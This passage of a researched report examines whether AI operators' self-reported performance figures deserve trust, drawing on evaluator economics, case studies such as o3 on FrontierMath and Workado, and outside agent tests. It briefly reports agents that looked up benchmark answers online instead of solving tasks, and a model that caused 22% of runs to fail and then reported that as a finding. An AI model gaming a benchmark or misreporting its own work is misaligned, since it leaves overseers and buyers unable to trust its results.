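Disclosure can still help despite these failures. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let experiment participants hand decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, to one of ten AI systems of varying quality. Some participants saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data. Even this partial label helped them avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems on offer. It helped less when bad systems dominated. In a market full of bad systems, participants who saw both measures avoided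 the bad ones but handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

The labels in the experiment were true, because the researchers wrote them. The result therefore supports giving buyers accurate figures, even incomplete ones, but it doesn't show that buyers can cope with figures the seller has chosen.

### What can back an operator's figure

The best argument for operator reporting is that nobody else has comparable data. An operator sees every conversation, in every shop, with every version of the agent, while an outside tester sees a sample that soon goes out of date. Chance alone typically moves a score of 87% by about 1.5 percentage points when it is based on 500 emails, but by only about 0.03 points when it is based on a million conversations.

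More data doesn't fix a flawed counting rule, though. An operator that counts silent customers as resolved gains as many percentage points over a million conversations as over a thousand. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) write that AI companies' evaluations of their own models are often "methodologically sophisticated" but still not credible. They build independent evaluations themselves, so this view serves their interests.

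An operator's data is most valuable for tracking change. If the reported resolution rate drops from 80% to 70% after a model update, with the same counting rule and mix of emails, something has probably got worse, however the operator defines "resolved". An outsider who tests once a year could miss the drop.

#### Reputation

Repeat customers can punish exaggeration by leaving. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) describes a model in which sellers keep quality high because they don't want to lose the profit they expect from future sales.

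An operator's incentive to report an honest figure depends on how quickly buyers notice an inflated one. Suppose an operator earns $1,000 a month from each shop. With an honest figure, it signs 10 shops that stay for three years, worth $360,000. With an inflated figure, it signs 20 shops that leave once they find out. If they find out after three months, the operator earns $60,000. If they take longer than 18 months, it earns more by exaggerating.

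Exaggerated claims about agents are slow to discover, partly because customers give up silently. Even when the shop sees poor results, the cause may be a new model rather than an exaggerated claim, because, as Mittal points out, a provider can replace the model without changing the advertisement. Erlei and colleagues found that participants learned only slightly during ten rounds, but the experiment simulated a large market where experience with one system is of little help in judging the next. A shop that stays with one operator should learn faster.

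Reputation still has some value when an agent changes often, because the operator stays the same. A shop can record what the operator promised for each version and how that version performed. If the first three promises were accurate, the shop has a reason to believe the fourth. This helps established operators more than new ones, and it doesn't restrain a start-up that expects to be sold within the year.

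#### Liability

False claims can also bring legal trouble, as Presto's did. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where lying is impossible, as two ends of a continuum. Operators fall somewhere between the two because they can lie, but the law may punish them for it.

Liability deters invented numbers better than it deters convenient definitions. The operator's 87% was true of its own 500 emails, so a shop that sued would have to argue that a true figure was misleading. A figure can also be true in March and wrong in June because the operator has since changed the model. Shops also don't sue over failures they never saw. Liability therefore adds the most credibility to a claim that states its formula, its dates and the version tested, because such a claim is much easier to prove false.

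#### Warranties and refunds

When quality is too hard to describe or verify, Grossman suggested that sellers guarantee an event that everyone can observe. A manufacturer can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and that promise costs more to the maker of a bad car.

Suppose an operator promises to pay shops $2 for every conversation its agent gets wrong, and shops will pay 50 cents more per conversation for an agent with that promise. A good agent gets 10% of conversations wrong, so the promise costs its operator an average of 20 cents per conversation and earns a net 30 cents. A poor agent gets 40% wrong, so the promise costs its operator 80 cents per conversation, a net loss of 30 cents, and only operators with good agents profit from offering it.

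If shops notice only a quarter of the failures, the promise costs the operator of a good agent 5 cents and the operator of a poor one 20 cents. Both operators now profit from making it, so the shop can't use it to tell the two agents apart. Raising the payment to $8 would restore the original costs, but operators would then have four times as much to gain from disputing each claim.

Who decides that a failure happened matters just as much. In Grossman's diamond example, the buyer can return the stone if "an objective party" finds that it is too light. Per-resolution pricing like Fin's or Zendesk's works like a small warranty because the shop doesn't pay for a failure, but the operator's own software does the counting.

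The payment also has to be big enough. Grossman's complete warranty covers the whole difference between success and failure. If a resolved email saves the shop $4 in staff time and a wrongly approved refund costs it $50, complete cover is $54. Waiving a 99-cent fee covers less than 2% of that. Operators have a fair reason to offer less than complete cover, because the shop also affects the failure rate. An agent will give wrong answers if the shop's returns policy is out of date, and a fully insured shop has less reason to update it. Grossman's basic model assumes that the buyer has no such influence.

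Warranties have one clear advantage for products that change often. A warranty that runs for the whole contract covers whatever model the operator is currently using, whereas a reported score may describe an agent that no longer exists.

### Conditions for giving a self-report weight

A shop can usually believe an operator's bad news without any backing, because an operator with a good agent has no reason to invent it. It can also believe advice about fit if the operator earns the same either way. A favorable figure about quality needs more behind it:

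1. **It could turn out to be false.** The operator gives the formula, the raw counts, the dates and the version of the agent.
2. **The buyer knows what the operator left out.** The figure covers every run or every customer, or both sides agreed on the test before it began.
3. **Someone else can see the failures.** The shop's staff might read 100 randomly chosen conversations that the agent handled. If the real rate is 70%, they would find 87 or more resolved less than once in a thousand tries.
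4. **It applies to the agent the buyer will get.** Otherwise, the operator updates the figure after each major change or keeps a guarantee in force.
5. **An operator with a poor agent would lose by publishing it.** The chance of exposure, multiplied by the loss if exposed, has to be greater than the gain from the claim.

The last condition is close to Mittal's condition that keeping up a false claim must cost more than the one-time gain from making it. If an inflated figure brings in $200,000 and exposure would cost $500,000 in refunds, penalties and lost customers, inflating the figure loses money on average only if the chance of exposure is above 40%. The first four conditions matter mainly because they raise that chance.

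A shop can rarely calculate any of this exactly, but it can ask what share of operators with poor agents would be willing and able to publish the same figure on the same terms. If the shop starts from a 30% chance that the agent is good, a high score makes a good agent more likely than a poor one only if that share is below about 41%.

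## How far self-reported AI results have differed from outside tests

Nobody knows what share of operators with poor agents publish high scores. The closest evidence comes from the few cases in which an outsider tested a product that its company had already scored. Most of these cases involve a developer's model or a simpler AI product rather than an operator's agent.

An outside test can produce a lower score than the company's own, even if the company didn't exaggerate, because the test used different tasks or less computing power. The company may also have advertised the best of several measurements, or had no evidence for its claim. A buyer such as a furniture shop can still use a score from different conditions if it knows what they were, but it can't rely on a claim without evidence.

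### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them unpublished so that models can't learn the answers in training. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

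OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and got only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

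Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor's post on the forum LessWrong, most contributors had assumed that the questions would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. Epoch conceded that its contract would have let it tell them an AI company was sponsoring the work. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and pointed to a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. But under the terms Epoch published, OpenAI would get the questions in that 50-problem set, though not the solutions. Epoch was also still finalizing the set, so it could not have been used to check the December score.

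Having the solutions can help a developer even if it never trains on them. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. The LessWrong post included a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which means checking a model's progress during development. A developer that does this can keep whichever version scores best, which raises the score just as publishing the best of ten runs would.

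OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch published its own result on April 18 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). In Epoch's test, the released model solved about 10% of the problems, roughly 15 percentage points below OpenAI's reported score. Chance probably doesn't explain a gap that large. If OpenAI used the older, 180-problem version of the benchmark, it counted about 45 solved problems, while Epoch counted about 29 out of 290. Chance typically moves the difference between two such scores by about 3.7 percentage points.

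Business Ghana quotes Epoch as saying the gap may exist because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power or different problems. Different problems can't explain the whole gap if the newer version kept all 180 problems from the older one, because o3 would have scored only 16% on those 180 even if they included all 29 problems it solved.

Computing power probably explains more of the gap. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology. The public version was also a different model, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles and had tested o3 before its release.

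OpenAI's December figures included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's later result, so a careful reader could have expected about 10%. The gap came mostly from test conditions, and partly from OpenAI's decision to announce the higher of its two scores. Epoch's result is also some evidence that the released model had not memorized the solutions, because a model that had memorized them could repeat them without much computing power.

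Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose such agreements publicly without being asked. It continued to work with OpenAI, which commissioned another, harder set of problems. Epoch now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict of interest statement.

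The benchmark also contained errors unrelated to who paid for it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on June 12 with 338 problems, fixed errors in 42% of problems. Scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Both of o3's scores, including the one from the outside test, were therefore probably too low as measures of its mathematical ability.

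Faulty benchmarks are common enough that an outside score shouldn't be treated as the truth. Epoch reviews other groups' benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a recent batch, it verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to judge another four.

### Workado's 98% accuracy

The clearest case of a company advertising a wrong accuracy figure involves a tool for detecting AI-written text, not an agent. Workado sold the tool mainly to marketers and other writers, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that Workado neither built the model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted.

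Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting AI-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and posted their test results online:

| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model caught | 53.2% |

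Workado used the 98.3% in the top row to sell a tool for marketing copy. The students had measured that figure on academic text, and they had also published more relevant results. In this report's terms, the students were the developer and Workado was the operator, so the developer's published tests showed that the operator's claim was misleading. Customers were unlikely to find those tests because they would first have had to know whose model they were using.

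The FTC announced that the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content was "just 53 percent", and an official called it no better than a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model detected, not its accuracy on all text. If people wrote half of the students' non-academic test texts, an overall accuracy of 74.5% means that the model correctly identified about 96% of the human-written ones, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Workado's claim was still about 24 points above the overall accuracy, which is the fairest comparison. The 45-point gap in the announcement instead compares claimed accuracy with the detection rate for AI-written text.

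The FTC finalized its order in August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time, and it must keep that evidence. It must also post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis of the proposed order. The posting requirement would have helped buyers most, because they would have learned from a description of the students' tests that the 98.3% score was for research abstracts.

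### Epic's sepsis warnings

Epic, which sells medical records software, offered hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was not an agent either, since it only calculated a risk score and alerted staff. Epic told customers that the model's "area under the curve" was 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

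*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At the alert level studied, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. About 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

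Most of the gap seems to come from how late each side counted the model's risk scores. The Michigan researchers excluded scores produced after sepsis had begun. When they included scores from the next three hours, the area under the curve rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. But by then doctors may already have suspected sepsis and ordered tests or antibiotics. The model can use those orders in its score, and an alert based on them would give doctors little new information.

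Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning hospitals should do before switching the model on. Tuning could improve the balance between missed cases and false alarms by changing the alert level. Unless the hospital also changed the model, it wouldn't change the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the alert level.

### Pieces Technologies and a rate that is hard to test

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records. Like the other two products, it was not an agent. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement and called the company's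 metrics "likely inaccurate", but did not give its own error rate.

The case therefore provides no measured gap between the company's reported rate and an outside test result. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate, according to Healthcare Dive, but outsiders cannot tell who was right.

A rate that low takes a lot of work to support. If it means severe errors per summary, and the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, clinicians would have to read about 300,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of reading. Software could pick out suspicious summaries for people to check, but then the rate would leave out any errors the software missed.

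The settlement dealt more with evidence than with the number itself. Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that Pieces had to define any such metric and explain how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor. A hospital that knows the definition and method can at least judge whether anyone could have measured such a rate. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that the state can rescind it after one.

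### Outside tests of agents

Outsiders now test many agents, usually to compare products rather than to check a company's own figure. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* to run agents under common conditions. They tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Because they chose the scaffolds themselves, a score below the developer's may only mean that the developer used a better one.

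The leaderboard's records of what agents did are more useful for judging claims. The researchers used a language model to help search these records and found agents that had looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. A company that checks only final answers could unknowingly count such a run as a success, and an outsider who sees only the published percentage couldn't find the mistake.

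Epoch AI's hand-graded tests are closer to what a buyer wants to know. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They still counted this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had handed it in.

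Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of them reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models matched a contractor's work at analyzing a data center.

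Neither developer had claimed that its model could do Epoch's work, so neither round showed that a company had exaggerated. The November result does show that a correct benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well a model does a particular job. The index showed no difference between the two leading models, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks. Those tasks were few and all came from one employer, so the gap could easily be different elsewhere.

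Outside evaluators can also make a product look worse than it is. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. This keeps the test difficult but lowers the average. If all tasks counted equally and Fable had scored 100% on that task, its average would have been about 68% instead of 65%.

A poor setup can distort results more. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models' abilities. A human evaluator could make the same mistake with an unfamiliar agent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tests agents on freelance projects. To avoid handicapping them, it runs each model in the strongest commercial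 scaffold available for its family.

### Company figures that held up

Outside tests have also confirmed companies' figures. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5, using a tool for running code, had solved about 26% of FrontierMath's main problem set. Epoch's own test gave about 25%, a difference well within what chance would produce. By then OpenAI had good reason to expect Epoch to check, so the match is weak evidence about companies that expect no check.

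A confirmed figure can still mislead a buyer if the product changes. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation itself tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 and measured about 76% on its puzzles within its usual cost limit. The test was sound and OpenAI reported the result accurately, but customers could not buy the version tested. The version available to them in April 2025 scored about 53% at its medium setting.

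Companies sometimes publish unflattering results too, and outsiders have agreed with them. OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, and reported that the grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The Center for AI Safety cites this to support its own finding that AI judges miss faults in agents' work. In one of its examples, a judge would have had to open the project file and inspect the geometry to spot a fake 3D image.

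In these cases, the companies' figures mostly held up when outsiders used the companies' own conditions. Outsiders reproduced Epic's range when they counted the later risk scores, OpenAI's lower-bound score for o3 matched Epoch's, and nobody disputed that Workado's model was 98.3% accurate on academic text. This fits the view that companies usually mislead by choosing which conditions and results to report, and seldom by inventing numbers. Some do make false claims, however, as Presto did when it said it had eliminated human order taking.

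### Why the gaps can't be averaged

The published cases can't show how much companies typically exaggerate, so a buyer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount, say 10 points, from the score on every sales page. A surprising gap gets news coverage and may attract a regulator, while a test that agrees with the company gets little attention and may never be published.

If inflated scores are more likely than correct ones to become public, the public cases will make companies' exaggeration look larger than it is. Suppose outsiders retest 100 companies' scores and find that 80 are correct and 20 are 15 points too high. The average exaggeration is 3 points. If all 20 of the inflated scores become public but only 8 of the correct ones do, the average among the public cases is 300 ÷ 28, or almost 11 points, which is more than three times the true average.

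The public cases could also understate how much companies typically exaggerate. Companies that allow outside tests may have less to hide, and the worst exaggerations may be in products that nobody has retested. Commercial claims like "resolves 87%" are particularly hard to retest because the conversations belong to the operator and its customers. The public cases therefore don't show whether the true average exaggeration is larger or smaller than theirs.

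The gaps also can't be meaningfully averaged, because they are measured on different scales. Epoch's and OpenAI's results differed by 15 percentage points in the share of problems solved, Workado's advertised accuracy was 24 percentage points too high, and the Michigan result was 0.13 to 0.20 below Epic's on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

To calculate a usable average, researchers would need to draw a random sample of companies' claims before anyone knew the test results, then publish every result. Existing data can't replace such a sample, because only about 900 of the pairings in *Evaluation Cards* had scores from more than one party, and those were not chosen at random.

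Testing each product twice would also help. Suppose an evaluator reruns the invented customer-service agent on fresh emails, with the operator's own setup and counting rule, and the agent resolves 82% instead of the advertised 87%. The 5-point drop would come from luck or from the operator's choice of emails and runs. If the agent then resolves 70% of the furniture shop's emails, the other 12 points come from the shop's different conditions. Another shop could reasonably subtract about 5 points from the same operator's next claim, but it would have to measure the effect of its own conditions.

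## How fees, access and career prospects bias an outside evaluator

An outside firm could rerun the invented operator's test on fresh emails and tell buyers whether the agent really resolves 87% of them. But suppose the operator picks the firm, pays it $200,000 a year and needs a new test for each version of the agent. If the firm reports 70%, the operator may hire someone else next time, so the firm has a stake in the score, much as the operator's own salespeople do.

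*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, warns that an evaluator that needs steady business from the companies it tests may produce favorable assessments to stay on good terms with them. The warning is about AI evaluators in general, and the paper supports it with reasoning but no data. Most measurements of this bias come from bond rating, medicine and accounting, where outsiders have been judging their own clients for much longer.

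### When leniency pays

A lenient evaluator doesn't have to falsify anything. It can simply accept the operator's choice of emails, exclusions and counting rule. In purely financial terms, leniency pays when

λV > qD

V is the present value of the fees the evaluator expects from this client. λ is how much a bad report raises the chance of losing the client. The deterrents to leniency are q, the chance that somebody detects it, and D, what the evaluator loses if they do.

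Suppose the evaluator expects $200,000 a year for five years and discounts future money at 10% a year. The present value of those fees, V, is then about $758,000. If a bad report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, leniency protects half of V, or $379,000 on average. Suppose also that being caught would cost the evaluator $3 million. Leniency is then profitable on average if the chance of detection is below about 12.6%. The expected loss is $300,000 at a 10% chance of detection and $600,000 at 20%.

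The condition is a variant of one in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), which models credit rating agencies. These agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. In the model, an agency inflates a rating whenever its fee exceeds the value of the reputation it expects to lose, and it earns the fee only if the borrower likes the rating enough to publish it. An AI evaluator on a fixed fee is paid whatever it reports, so its temptation to inflate results comes from the prospect of another contract.

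D depends heavily on how many other clients the evaluator has. Suppose an evaluator that is exposed loses all its other clients, each worth $758,000, and nothing else. An evaluator with 20 clients would lose the other 19, worth $14.4 million, so leniency toward one client pays only if the chance of detection is below about 2.6%. An evaluator with two clients would lose only one more, so leniency pays at any chance below 50%. *Fee dependence*, the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one company, therefore matters more than the size of the fee.

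Bolton and colleagues' model also predicts more inflated ratings for large and repeat clients, and they cite two studies consistent with this. In one, agencies rated large issuers of structured products (securities built from bundles of loans) more favorably. In the other, repeat issuers were more likely to stay with an agency that had given them a favorable early rating, which suggests that λ is above zero in that market.

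For evaluations of AI agents, the chance of detection, q, is probably low, because buyers discover exaggerated claims slowly or not at all. Delay also lowers the expected loss. If exposure comes only after three years, a $3 million loss is equivalent to losing $2.25 million today, and leniency is profitable as long as the chance of detection is below about 17%.

The inequality leaves out professional pride and honesty, which may outweigh a few hundred thousand dollars. Epoch AI published an o3 score well below OpenAI's, even though OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. One such case can't show how often evaluators resist the pressure, because outsiders don't hear about the reports that evaluators softened.

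### Shopping for the kindest rating

A published score can be too high even if every evaluator is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model a seller who can get private ratings from two agencies and then decide which to publish. Both agencies are right on average, but a seller who publishes only the higher rating misleads investors, because the higher of two honest estimates is on average too high.

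Suppose an agent's true resolution rate is 75% and each evaluator's result typically misses by 4 points in either direction. If the operator commissions two evaluations and publishes the better one, the published figure will average 77.3%. With five, it will average 79.7%. Publishing the best of ten internal runs inflates the figure in the same way, but with outside evaluators the operator can truthfully call the result independent on its sales page.

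If the agencies nearly agree, the seller does better by publishing both ratings than by shopping for the higher one, because investors pay more for an asset they are less uncertain about. Skreta and Veldkamp show that shopping becomes profitable once assets are complex enough for honest ratings to differ. A seller who plans to shop may then prefer an even more complex product, which gives a wider spread of ratings to choose from. But investors largely ignore ratings that are too noisy, which limits how much complexity helps the seller. The bias also depends on investors not realizing that the products have become harder to rate.

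Evaluators of AI agents are far from agreeing with one another. In the earlier example, two honest evaluators who disagreed only about whether to count silent customers could report 40% and 65%, and the operator could choose between them.

More competition among evaluators makes it easier for an operator to shop for a favorable report. Skreta and Veldkamp find that extra rating agencies worsen the bias, and Bolton and colleagues find that a market with two agencies can work less well than one with a single agency, even though investors could learn more from two ratings. They quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, as saying "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". An operator can shop only if it can keep the unfavorable reports private.

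### A bond rater that changed its customers

Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's both once charged investors for bond ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between the two dates to study the effect of charging issuers, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

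While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain the rise, because it should have raised Moody's ratings as well. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably earned it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

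*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) suggests a more benign explanation, that companies share more private information with an agency they have hired. In this study, the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and those agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults. S&P's earlier ratings may therefore have been too low. Better information could also explain why ratings rose most for weaker bonds, since private information matters more when default is a real possibility. It less easily explains why ratings rose more for bonds with higher fees.

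The same ambiguity will arise with agents. An evaluator that the operator pays might report a higher score because it is lenient, or because the operator's engineers helped it set the agent up properly. Bond researchers could compare ratings with later defaults. For a customer-service agent, the nearest equivalent to defaults is the number of emails the shop's staff end up handling, which few outsiders see. The size of the bond effect is a poor guide to how large any effect in AI would be. Jiang and colleagues also couldn't assign the payment scheme at random, whereas researchers studying pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, could.

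A rater paid by the people who use its ratings may not be neutral either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors favor results that suit their client's position. Scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduced the bias. The furniture shop's head of customer service has already told her finance director that the agent is good, so an evaluator she hires might feel some pressure to agree.

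### Sponsors and drug trials

Medicine has much more data on who pays for a test. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

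Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

Standard checks of method didn't explain the difference. The industry-sponsored studies were no worse on most of them and were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. A buyer who checks an AI evaluation against a list of good practices could miss the same kind of bias.

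The review can't rule out that companies sponsor trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was compared with the same alternatives without that sponsorship.

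Oostrom traced most of this gap to publication bias. Trials were more likely to be published if they favored the sponsor's drug, and including the unpublished trials shrank the gap. The gap was also smaller after leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. She found no sign that sponsors had biased the design of their trials through dosage, length or choice of patients, although she could check only the features recorded in the reports.

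The evidence from drug studies carries over to AI fairly well as a warning about selective publication, because hiding a result costs an operator much less than it costs a drug company. A late-stage clinical trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, while all the tests for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000. The drug studies are weaker evidence about hired outsiders, because drug companies carry out many of the sponsored studies themselves and the Cochrane figures combine these with studies that a company only paid for.

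### Bias that the evaluator doesn't notice

The inequality describes an evaluator who knows that a softer report is worth money. Professionals may also move toward a client's view without intending to. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had.

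The auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The clients weren't real, so nobody stood to gain a fee or a future contract. If the role had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The auditors' own valuations leaned in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The effect could be larger in practice, because the auditors in the study were probably on guard against bias. They had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had just shut down after a scandal. But Moore and colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases, and the effect could be smaller in routine work, which leaves less room for judgment.

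A further experiment tested whether people can set a bias aside when they are paid to be accurate. The 112 participants, who were not auditors, played buyers, sellers or their advisers in the sale of a company. The advisers gave a public valuation and then a private one that only the researchers saw. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of an expert panel's value. Their private valuations still favored the side they advised. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their biased estimates.

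A larger penalty or a higher chance of detection deters an evaluator that knows it is being lenient, but may have little effect on one that sincerely believes the silent customers were satisfied. How much leniency changes a score depends on how many cases are doubtful. If 250 of 1,000 customers are silent and an evaluator passes 29% of them instead of 21%, the resolution rate rises by 2 percentage points. Automatically graded coding tests leave much less to the evaluator's judgment, though someone still has to choose the tests.

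An evaluator that sells other services to the companies it ranks can also favor its customers by accident. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, were concerned about firms such as Scale AI, which sold training data to model developers and ranked their models. They simulated two such firms, using GPT-4o as the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the staff of the other. Each firm answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set of answers. Both firms then compared the two copies' replies to 805 queries.

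GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39.1% of the time. Buying training data from an evaluator could therefore gain a developer almost 12 percentage points in that evaluator's preferences, even if the evaluator kept its test questions secret and tried to be fair. This was one small simulation with models that are now old, and human staff might have more or less consistent tastes than the models did.

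### Evaluators that charge nothing

Even an unpaid evaluator can rely on the company it evaluates for models, data, computing credits or future invitations. This reliance is *access dependence*, and in the inequality V then stands for the value of that access. A university group might receive only $20,000 a year in free credits, but the access is worth far more to it if its grants and publications depend on testing new models early. To test an operator's customer-service agent, an evaluator needs at least a test account and probably real conversations, both of which the operator controls.

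*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* is the most detailed study of such dependence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, examined 47 candidates in detail and kept 12. Three researchers separately coded each project from public documents, then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

The independence rating depended on who controlled the evaluation's design and its resources (computing power, data, funding and access to models). An evaluator counted as controlling its resources if no provider could withdraw them at will during the funded period. A charitable grant met this rule, while free credits from a technology company gave only partial control. Independence was "high" if the evaluator controlled design, testing and publication, and "partial" if it controlled design and publication but relied on resources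 that someone else could take away.

| Control over design | Control over resources | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-led | African-led | Sunbird, SAfriSenti | High |
| African-led | Partial | Lelapa | Partial |
| African-led | External | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| Shared | External | Kenya's part in a joint test of agents | Minimal |
| External | External | A joint multilingual test | None |
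| External | External | Two medical studies with no African author in design or analysis | Not assessed |
| African-led | None used | Two reviews that ran no models | For the critique or analysis only |

No team reached high independence through control of the design alone. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows largely from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also seem to have applied the rule on credits unevenly. They counted Lelapa's free credits from Microsoft as partial control, but AfroBench's credits from Google and OpenAI as external. The independence ratings would probably be the same either way.

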